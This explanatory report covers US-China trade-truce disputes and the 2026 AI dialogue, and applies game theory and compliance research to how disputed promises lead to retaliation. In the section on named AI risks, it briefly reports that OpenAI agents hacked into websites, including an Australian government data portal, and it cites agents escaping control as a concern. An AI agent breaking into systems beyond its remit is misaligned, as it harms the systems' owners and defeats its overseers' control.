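# US-China talks on AI risk, and how disputed truce commitments can lead to miscalculation

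## The trade truce, the AI talks and the meaning of miscalculation

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), are negotiating on both trade and AI in December 2026. They are also observing a trade truce, a mutual suspension of tariffs and export controls that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but in September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run to 10 January 2027, according to Prokerala's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). The two presidents met again in November without announcing a further extension, as Fakti.bg's *China to bear the brunt of Trump's new tariff offensive* noted. Washington complains that Beijing has broken a commitment to ease supplies of rare earths, metals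 that manufacturers need for magnets and motors, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). In late November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, rising to 40% if the trade talks failed.

In September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for discussing serious AI incidents. Beijing calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, as in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Washington prefers "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", the White House wording reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump and Xi should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Xi will probably attend, but this is not certain.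 On 4 December Trump told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, and did not give the rank of its delegation, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*.

### Meetings from 2023 to 2026

- Woodside, California, 15 November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to reopen contacts between their militaries and to hold government talks on AI.
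- Geneva, 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials held the first of those AI talks and issued no joint statement.
- Lima, 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Geneva, 10–11 May 2025: Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng negotiated a first trade truce, of 90 days.
- Busan, 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agreed the truce that is now in force.
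- Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, two standing bodies for economic questions.
- Washington, 23–25 September 2026: Trump and Xi established the AI dialogue, agreed on the incident channel and endorsed the extension of the truce.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met beside the summit of Asia-Pacific economies and, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

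### Who negotiates what

Economic officials conduct most of the talks, on AI as well as on trade. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and he met He Lifeng to create the AI dialogue, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the White House National Security Council and the State Department sent the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. Bessent also proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

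Other economic agencies write the rules that the negotiators argue about. The Office of the US Trade Representative investigates other countries' trade practices and can then propose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The US Commerce Department issues the controls on chips, and China's Ministry of Commerce issues those on minerals and other goods. The Board of Trade deals only with goods that neither side considers sensitive, which excludes advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

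The foreign ministries prepare the summits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Wang Yi discussed Xi's trip to Florida by telephone on 12 November, according to *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami* (Varela, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry also publishes the Chinese account of what the presidents told each other, which regularly covers Taiwan as well as trade and AI.

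In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which People's Daily listed separately from the AI channel. An AI program that broke into a military network could fall under either the memorandum or the AI channel, and public information doesn't establish which officials would handle it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported finding no information on who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

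The presidents settle the largest questions themselves, often in conversation. The American public learned of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. At about that time, the White House had not yet published an account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

### The AI risks that the two governments name

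The September texts mention only "risks and benefits", so the details come from individual statements. Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Bessent has mentioned cyberattacks that use Chinese models, prompt warnings about serious incidents, and human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists shared concerns that include the hacking of infrastructure, people using AI to help build biological weapons, military use, and AI agents (programs that carry out online tasks independently) escaping control. The last of these has already happened on a small scale. The American company OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into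 websites, including an Australian government data portal. A private group with a biological weapon would threaten both governments, so both have an interest in keeping the knowledge needed to build one from spreading. Their interests conflict on military use, because each fears what the other's forces might do with the technology.

### Six terms

A commitment is something a government says it will or won't do, in writing or orally, whether or not it is legally binding. For example, the White House announced after the September summit that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. The announcement is in the fact sheet that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reprinted.

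A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting, so two governments' readouts may differ. None of the eight entries in China's list of outcomes from the same summit mentions coal. The White House reported an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while China wrote that Iran "should honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". China may well buy the coal even though its list omits it. But officials who work from only one of the texts will have a different list of promises from their counterparts.

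A misperception is a false belief about what the other side intends, can do or has promised. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If nobody had ordered the intrusion but the victim's government concluded that the other government had, that would be a misperception.

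A miscalculation is a decision, based on a misperception, that brings a conflict the decider did not expect or want. This is narrower than journalists' frequent use of the word for any blunder in a negotiation. It excludes gambles, in which a government foresees retaliation and accepts it, even if the outcome is very damaging. The 40% tariff threat could lead to a miscalculation because its trigger is unclear. Washington has not spelled out what would bring the higher rate, except that an unnamed official said it could follow if Beijing failed to comply with last year's trade deal, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Chinese officials might assume that slow mineral shipments would not trigger the tariff, leave them slow, and then face a tariff they would have made major concessions to avoid.

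Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need a licence to sell legged robots that meet performance thresholds such as a speed of at least 20 km/h, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). On the American side, Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H200, the most advanced chip it may sell there. Licensing lets officials speed up or slow down trade in a product without changing the rule, so a foreign government that sees only the shipments will find it hard to tell why they have fallen.

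Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and rules of behaviour, make intentions clearer without limiting weapons or technology. The incident channel is one such measure, because agreeing to answer calls does not require either government to give up AI models or chips.

### Cheating, honest disagreement and divided governments

A government can fail to do what another expected for quite different reasons that look the same from outside. For example, a year into the truce, Chinese shipments of rare earths to the United States were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

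The shortfall could be deliberate cheating. In that case, Chinese leaders know they promised to allow the mineral exports and are holding them back to keep some leverage.

It could also come from an honest difference in interpretation. The White House said the September talks on minerals aimed to return shipments to "appropriate levels" but gave no figure, and the Chinese list of outcomes does not mention rare earths. A Chinese official who believes that his government promised to suspend certain controls, but never promised a quantity, can look at the same shipments and conclude in good faith that China has kept its word.

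Or the government's agencies could be acting against each other. The leaders may have meant what they promised while the officials who grant licences carry on as before, out of caution or because nobody told them to change.

Public evidence does not settle which of these explains the rare-earth shortfall, and more than one may be true. There is more evidence in a case from the American side. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Trump was Xi's "best option". In her account, officials in Beijing attributed the new curbs to divisions within the administration, so they had reason to preserve the relationship with the president, negotiate with the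 friendlier members of his team and hold off on new rare-earth controls. Beijing did show restraint the following week, when it extended its pause on export curbs for the industrial minerals gallium, germanium and antimony (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

The divisions were real, and Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for being too lax in not putting one company, Megaspeed International, on a trade blacklist. But they explain the chip rule less well than they seem to. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, therefore helped write the restriction while also running the AI talks with China. Asked about disagreement in the cabinet, Bessent replied that "we're all committed to following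 President Trump's instructions". Chinese officials who attributed the rule to a hawkish faction acting without the president may have been wrong. If so, their restraint also rested on a misperception, though one that kept the peace for the time being.

Some signs help distinguish the causes of an apparent breach. Cheating usually involves concealment, since a government that thinks it is within its rights has little reason to hide its actions. An honest difference of reading often shows in the two governments' readouts on the day of the agreement, before either has a motive to reinterpret it. If a government's agencies are at odds, a complaint to its leader may be enough to change what happens. These signs are not conclusive, partly because a cheating government can blame a slow licensing office. The accuser still has to act on some view of the cause. A penalty may deter a government that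 is cheating, but one that believes it has kept its promise will see the penalty as the first breach.

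## How a disputed promise leads to retaliation

Before a government punishes another for breaking a promise, it compares the other government's conduct with its own understanding of the promise, then judges how likely it is that the other is cheating. It can make a mistake at either step even if it reasons sensibly. If it retaliates, the accused government goes through the same two steps, starting from a different understanding of the promise.

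### Six ways to read one commitment differently

Negotiators often see a disagreement coming and cannot settle it, so they agree on wording that each can take in its own way. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave this as one reason why treaties are ambiguous. Another is that drafters cannot foresee most of the situations in which somebody will apply their words. The resulting disagreements fall into six kinds:

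- Scope: which actions the promise covers. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and it was debatable whether the ban covered that. In 2025 Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether their Geneva truce ruled out new American chip restrictions.
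- Baseline: the date or level from which the parties measure a change. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% means little until they have fixed the starting year.
- Duration: how long the promise lasts. A government that suspends an export control may mean to bring it back when the truce ends, while its partner believes the control has gone for good.
- Conditions: what else must happen. One government may see its promise as payment for the other's, and stop performing when the other does. The other may think that each promise stands on its own.
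- Who is bound: the president, every agency or private companies as well. Pollution treaties formally bind states, but the emissions come from power stations and drivers, so a state can pass every law it promised and still miss the target.
- Language: whether the texts in two languages mean the same thing.

### The English and Chinese texts of 1979

On 1 January 1979, the United States and China opened diplomatic relations with a joint communiqué. In the English text, Washington "acknowledges the Chinese position that there is but one China" and that Taiwan is part of it (reproduced in USC US-China Institute, 1979). Acknowledging a position can simply mean admitting that someone holds it. But the Chinese text uses 承认 (chengren), which can also mean recognising a government, so a Chinese reader can take the sentence to mean that Washington accepts the claim.

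The White House had not noticed that the Chinese verb had changed. The Shanghai Communiqué, which President Richard Nixon had agreed with China in 1972, used 认识到 (renshi dao), a weaker expression closer to "is aware". In December 1978 White House staff worked entirely from the English draft, and Leonard Woodcock, the head of the American liaison office in Beijing, assured them that the translation posed no problems. According to *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979), a memorandum by the National Security Council's China specialist, they learned of the problem only afterwards. State Department historians add in notes to the memorandum that Stapleton Roy, a diplomat in Woodcock's office, had spotted the new verb late on 15 December, but the office did not report it to Washington. Chinese officials had told the office that the choice had no substantive significance,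 several dictionaries supported them, and the announcement was imminent.

Oksenberg prepared a reply in case anyone complained. He wrote that both governments had worked from the English text, and that the United States had signed nothing and had expressed its own view in English. Britain's communiqué with China also used 承认, which the British translated as "acknowledge". According to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations*, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher later told a Senate hearing that Washington regarded the English text as binding. The English version of the next communiqué still used "acknowledged" (American Institute in Taiwan, *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic*, 1982).

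The two governments never agreed on what the sentence means, but each knows how the other reads it. So when a Chinese official cites it as proof that Washington accepts China's claim to Taiwan, an American official has no reason to conclude that China has begun to act in bad faith.

### How suspicion grows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much that knowledge matters. Suppose one government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is cheating. Then it sees something ambiguous, such as a month of slow export licences. It thinks a cheating government would behave like this 80% of the time, and an honest government that reads the text differently would do so 20% of the time.

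Of 1,000 governments in this position, 100 would be cheats and 900 would be honest. Eighty of the cheats and 180 of the honest governments would slow their licences, 260 in total, so the observer should put the chance that a government that slowed its licences is cheating at 80/260, or about 31%. If there is a second slow month, 64 cheats and 36 honest governments will have slowed their licences twice, and the chance of cheating rises to 64%.

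If the observer instead knows how the other government reads the text, it expects an honest partner to issue licences slowly 60% of the time. After one slow month, the possible partners still include 80 cheats, but now also 540 honest governments, so the probability that the partner is cheating is 80/620, or about 13%.

| Slow months seen | Chance of cheating, if the observer expects slow licences from an honest government 20% of the time | The same, at 60% |
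|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |

If punishing an honest partner would do as much harm as letting a cheat go unpunished, the observer should retaliate once it puts the chance of cheating above 50%. Two slow months are enough to push an observer past that point if it doesn't know how the other side interprets the promise, but an observer that does know stays well below 50%. The percentages are invented, and no government could measure the real ones. But the comparison shows why it is useful to ask the other side, before anything has gone wrong, what it thinks it has promised.

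The calculation for the second month also assumes that an honest government decides afresh each month how to read the text, which is usually false in these disputes. A government with an unusual reading tends to keep it. If all 180 honest governments that slowed their licences in the first month did so again in the second, 64 of the 244 slow governments would be cheats, and the chance of cheating would be 26%, slightly less than after the first month. The observer should therefore be a little less suspicious after the second slow month, even though repetition feels like proof of bad faith.

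In a 1968 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when it is ambiguous. An official who already expects cheating may therefore never consider how often an honest partner would have taken the same disputed action.

### Tit-for-tat with errors

Once both sides are reacting to each other, one mistaken judgment can cause many rounds of retaliation. Researchers usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect score less than two who always cooperate.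 Dai, who studies how international institutions provide information about compliance, notes that this one simple model has largely shaped research on such institutions since the mid-1980s.

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament among 14 strategies for the game. Tit-for-tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. *Include noise*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod tournament software, gives an example with errors. In the fourth round, an error turned one player's cooperation into a defection. The other player defected in response in the fifth round, the first did the same in the sixth, and they took turns defecting until a second error left both defecting every round.

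The long-run damage can be derived in a few lines. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates in a given round, and suppose that each player misreads the other's move 5% of the time. A player sees cooperation either when the other cooperated and it read the move correctly, which has probability 0.95p, or when the other defected and it misread the move, which has probability 0.05(1 − p). Since tit-for-tat copies what it sees, the sum of the two is its own chance of cooperating in the next round. In the long run this chance stops changing, so

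p = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p),

which gives 0.1p = 0.05, and p = 0.5. Each player ends up cooperating half the time, and both cooperate together in only a quarter of rounds.

Cooperation falls toward one half at any error rate above zero, because the rate cancels out of the equation. Fewer errors only slow the decline. With 5% errors, players who start by cooperating cooperate only 67% of the time after ten rounds, and with 1% errors they take about fifty rounds to fall that far. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this.

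Suppose, then, that each player forgives one perceived defection in three. It now cooperates whenever it sees cooperation, and a third of the time when it sees defection. Its chance of seeing cooperation is 0.05 + 0.9p, as before, so

p = 1/3 + 2/3 × (0.05 + 0.9p) = 0.367 + 0.6p,

and p is about 0.92. The average score rises from 2.25 points a round to 2.91, close to the 3 that players who never erred would get.

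A player who forgives too often can be exploited. Defecting once against a cooperator gains a player 2 points, but the defector loses 3 if the victim retaliates. If the victim forgives a third of the time, it retaliates two thirds of the time, so the expected loss is also 2. Without errors, a player can therefore forgive up to one defection in three before a single defection becomes profitable. With 5% errors, the victim misses some defections and the limit is a little lower, but players who forgive one in four are still safe from exploitation and cooperate 88% of the time.

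*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with contrition. A contrite player that defects by accident accepts the punishment without hitting back. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrition did even better against players that had. But contrition is hard to apply to a disputed promise, because a contrite player has to know that it made the mistake, and a government that sincerely reads the text differently thinks it cooperated.

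### What the model leaves out

The model's errors are random, but a difference in how two sides interpret a promise is systematic. Suppose there are no accidents, but one player always mistakes the other's cooperation for defection. Under strict tit-for-tat, that player never cooperates after the opening round, and the other soon stops too. Forgiveness works well against accidents but only partly restores cooperation here. If both players forgive one defection in three, the mistaken player cooperates a third of the time and the other 56% of the time, well below 92%.

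*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau) presents a technique for recognising accidents by looking for anomalies in another player's behaviour. It would help with a shipment held up by mistake, but less with an exporter that has applied the same rule every month since the agreement, because that behaviour contains no anomaly.

The players in the basic model also cannot talk to each other. Governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate, and some have set up a consultative commission, a permanent body for raising such questions in private. They can also choose a small response or a large one, while the model allows only full cooperation or full defection. Finally, the model's players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, each would be tempted to defect in that round, because the other could not punish it afterward. A truce with an expiry date has some of the same weakness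 unless both governments expect to renew it.

### Whether to clarify or to punish

Chayes and Chayes thought governments rarely violate treaties on purpose. They attributed apparent breaches to ambiguity, to states lacking the money or skill to carry out their obligations, and to changes that take longer than the treaty's schedule allows. On this view, a government accused of a breach should have a chance to defend itself, and the remedy is usually more information, technical help or a better way to settle disputes. They warned that punishing a minor violation could set off what Axelrod had called "a long echo of alternating retaliations".

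They admitted that their general picture was an assumption. Nobody had measured how often states keep their agreements, and they doubted that anyone could. For example, it is unclear how a researcher should weigh Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that even a perfect compliance record could mislead, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that expect no enforcement may sign only agreements that require little change. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

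Their tariff example shows how quickly the punishment needed to deter cheating grows as a treaty becomes more ambitious. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a cheat faces two periods of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and beyond a cut of about 37% even permanent punishment is not enough. The punishment must take away at least what the cheat gained, but it doesn't need to match the offence or the victim's loss.

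The history of trade law supports Downs and colleagues. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT, cut trade barriers further and made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The evidence from arms control is more mixed. Downs and colleagues conceded that the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, but argued that the collapse of the Soviet system made the treaties hard to judge.

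They also used the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret, which looks like cheating, but another violation they listed was a disputed reading of the treaty. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the US Navy justified the extra weight with a clause that allowed 3,000 tons for defences against air and submarine attack.

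The two sides of this debate are probably right about different agreements. The US-China trade truce requires both governments to suspend measures they would otherwise use, so each is tempted to cheat, and the threat of retaliation may help hold the truce together. A promise to answer calls about AI incidents requires much less. But a penalty deters cheating only if honest governments can tell how to avoid it, and in the tariff model everyone knows what counts as a violation. When an agreement requires major concessions but has vague terms, each side has a reason to cheat and a reason to punish, and they have no shared way of telling when punishment is deserved.

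### War with and without misperception

Scholars also disagree about how much false beliefs matter when a dispute turns violent. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, found such beliefs before both world wars. In 1914, for example, Germany expected Britain to stay neutral. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, described several ways that errors can lead to war, including overconfidence, pre-emptive strikes and spirals of mutual hostility. A government can also make the opposite error, trusting an enemy and failing to prepare.

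Jervis qualified this argument. He defined misperception broadly, to include misjudging the consequences of one's own policy, and he gave examples of wars that governments entered knowing the risks. In 1904 the Japanese army thought it had an even chance of beating Russia, and Japan attacked because its military position was getting worse. Correcting an error also does not always keep the peace. Jervis wrote that Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner if they had understood him.

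A government's belief about its partner's honesty is hard to prove mistaken, even afterwards. If the government put the chance of cheating at 31% and later learned that its partner was honest, 31% may still have been right given the evidence it had.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that know war is costly do not find a bargain instead. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger would win a war 80% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave the stronger state with 70 and the weaker with 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 would leave both better off than war. Fearon argues that miscalculation alone does not explain why they fought, because they could have talked and corrected the error.

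He answers that governments may not believe each other. Each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and each has an incentive to exaggerate to get a better deal. The same problem arises with a disputed promise. An accused government can explain that it reads the text differently, but a government that was cheating would say the same, so this should not change the accuser's mind much. A readout from the day of the agreement is more convincing because it predates the dispute.

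Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, which requires no false beliefs. Two governments may both want a deal and agree on what it means, yet one of them will have a reason to break it later, perhaps because that government is growing stronger. The other can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to AI and argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to build an AI far more capable than humans. Such a war would not be a miscalculation if both sides saw the danger accurately. Clearer promises would not prevent it, because the weaker side fears that the other will break its promise when the balance of power changes.

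### The case for leaving words vague

Some agreements exist only because negotiators left some terms undefined. When the United States and China negotiated the Shanghai Communiqué, neither would give way on Taiwan. In the text, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait "maintain there is but one China", and did not challenge that position. The Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013) praises the ingenuity of this wording, which left Washington free to keep supporting Taiwan. A foundation devoted to Nixon's legacy can be expected to admire his diplomacy, but it is hard to think of a precise sentence about Taiwan that both governments could have accepted in 1972.

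Vague wording also saves time. In a review of research on treaty violation, Simmons cites the argument that states prefer soft language ("should" instead of "must") when negotiating is difficult, and hard language when they want to avoid difficult dealings later. Vague wording therefore postpones some of the work until after the agreement is signed.

Detailed treaties can fail too. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that a list of forbidden acts suggests that anything not listed is allowed, and that only a few experts may be able to understand a very long treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted for decades even though its article on military preparation requires members to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack without specifying how much. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity can make international law harder to apply to new technologies.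 This could easily happen with AI, since a rule that named today's models or chips might be obsolete within a year.

Whether a vague promise is safe depends on what it requires. The sentence about Taiwan requires no deliveries, so the two governments can interpret it differently for decades without either having to decide whether the other has kept its promise. With a promise to restore mineral shipments to "appropriate levels", that question comes up again every month when the trade figures are published.

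## The Geneva trade truce of May 2025 and its two breakdowns

In early May 2025, the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American goods. Bessent, He Lifeng and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. In a joint statement on 12 May, the two governments cut the rates to 30% and 10%, DW reported. Within three weeks Trump accused China of breaking the agreement. Negotiators repaired it in London in June, and it broke down again in October.

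### What the two governments promised

The truce set exact tariff terms. Before it, the American rate combined a general tariff of 125% with a separate 20% that Trump had imposed over China's role in the fentanyl trade, according to the law firm Fredrikson. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), the United States cancelled the increases Trump had ordered on 8 and 9 April, which lowered the general tariff to 34%. It then suspended 24 points of that for 90 days and kept the other 10, so the total American rate, including the fentanyl tariff, was 30%. China made matching cuts to its own tariff. If the 90 days had run out without a new deal, the suspended 24 points would have returned, raising the American rate to 54% and the Chinese rate to 34%.

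China also made a much less exact promise to suspend or end the "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States since April 2", the date of Trump's first general tariff order. The negotiators did not list the countermeasures. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Geopolitechs printed beside the English in *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva*, uses 针对美国 (zhendui Meiguo) for "against the United States". The verb means "to target", which fits a measure naming the United States slightly better than a general rule that happens to hurt it, but either text could be read as including or excluding such general rules.

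The statement contains no reference to rare earths, no American promise about export controls, and no promise by either side to avoid adding new restrictions. A Chinese trade lawyer quoted in Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal* pointed out that there was no "standstill clause" and concluded that China could respond in kind if Washington kept adding controls.

### Whether the rare-earth controls were countermeasures

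On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump's tariff order, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and some magnets containing them. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) cites national security and non-proliferation as the reasons and names no country. On 4 and 9 April, MOFCOM also barred 28 American companies from buying Chinese goods with military uses and 17 from trading with China or making new investments there.

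On 14 May, the deadline in the joint statement, Beijing suspended the measures against the named companies, according to Geopolitechs, but left the licensing system in place. Whether this kept the promise is a dispute about scope, because it depends on which measures count as countermeasures "against" someone.

The American reading relies on timing. The ministry created the licensing system two days after the tariffs and on the same day as sanctions that everyone agreed were retaliation. In a 12 May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), the White House said the deal would "eliminate retaliation".

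The Chinese reading relies on the wording and on who had to apply for licences. Exporters needed one whatever the destination, and other countries suffered too. The Indian scooter maker Bajaj Auto said that Chinese officials had approved none of more than 30 applications for shipments to Indian companies, according to *Trump Seeks Xi Call as Rare Earth Clash Escalates*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

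Beijing did not defend this reading when it first had the chance. At a press conference on 15 May, a Reuters reporter asked whether the clause meant that China would soon suspend the rare-earth controls. The spokeswoman, He Yongqian, replied that she didn't "have anything to offer at this moment", according to the transcript from MOFCOM (2025). When a CNBC reporter asked two weeks later what would lead China to lift them, she called controls on goods with both civilian and military uses an "international common practice", according to the 29 May transcript from MOFCOM (2025). The ministry did not set out what it thought China had promised until 2 June, when it said that China had lifted the measures aimed at the American "reciprocal tariffs", in a statement reproduced by the National Institute for South China Sea Studies. This was narrower than the joint statement, which covered countermeasures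 against the United States and not only those against its tariffs.

Washington may also have had an oral promise in mind. Seed Daily, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that resuming rare-earth exports had been a key American demand in Geneva. But the Americans did not describe the Chinese promise consistently. Bloomberg reported them as saying they had cut tariffs because China agreed to lift some of its export controls. An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald, that China was slow to keep promises to issue licences. Bessent later complained that magnets "were not flowing as fast as previously agreed", according to Transport Topics. Lifting controls, issuing licences and shipping magnets at an agreed speed are different promises, and China could keep one while breaking another.

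Rare earths were running short, and in May Ford temporarily closed a Chicago factory because it lacked parts made with them. Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, said export approvals were coming more slowly than industry wanted, but he attributed some of the delay to officials learning a new system.

### The guidance on Huawei's chips

Beijing's own complaint began with a US action on 13 May, the day after the joint statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, warned companies about three AI chips from the Chinese firm Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

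BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) builds on existing rules. American export law covers many foreign chips designed with American software or made on equipment that depends on American technology. BIS reasoned that the law probably covered Huawei's advanced chips, and that they had probably been designed and made without the required American licence. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell or use an item they know involves such a violation. A company in any country that ran its AI programs on a Huawei Ascend chip could therefore face fines, or its staff could face prison. BIS exempted only those who obtained a chip purely to analyse it.

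In its first press release, BIS said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke American law. It soon replaced this with a warning about "the risks" of using them (Fortune, 2025), which remains in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). On 19 May, MOFCOM replied that the new wording had not changed the substance (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). This objection had some merit, because BIS still threatened users with imprisonment in the guidance.

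Both BIS documents are dated 13 May, but CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, dated the original notice 7 May. If CGTN were right, the guidance would have come before the truce and could hardly have broken it.

On 15 May He Yongqian condemned the guidance as "unilateral coercion" without mentioning the Geneva agreement, but on 19 May the ministry said publicly that the guidance had seriously violated the Geneva consensus, and that it had already told Washington so in private. The word "consensus" mattered because the joint statement contained no commitment that the guidance could violate. Chinese officials were relying on what they thought the two sides had understood during the talks, much as American officials did over rare earths.

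### From the accusation of 30 May to London

In the last week of May, Washington restricted sales to China of jet-engine technology, chip-design software and some chemicals and machinery, reportedly in response to China's continued restrictions on rare earths (Ma, 2025, *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced that the United States would revoke some Chinese students' visas.

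On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US". He did not say how, but Greer told CNBC the same day that China was "slow rolling" its compliance and holding back minerals and magnets. Neither man threatened a new tariff. China's embassy responded by complaining about American chip controls. On 2 June MOFCOM listed the Ascend guidance, the software ban and the visa decision as breaches of the Geneva consensus, and the next day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the American accusation had no factual basis.

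Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, at Trump's request according to Chinese reports, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. *London Calling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting framework, under which China would review licence applications faster and the United States would withdraw its recent controls and continue to admit Chinese students. The licences would last six months, and trusted American companies would have a "green channel". The fast track excluded specialised rare earths for military use, such as samarium, according to *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved, sources say*, a Reuters report in Arab News.

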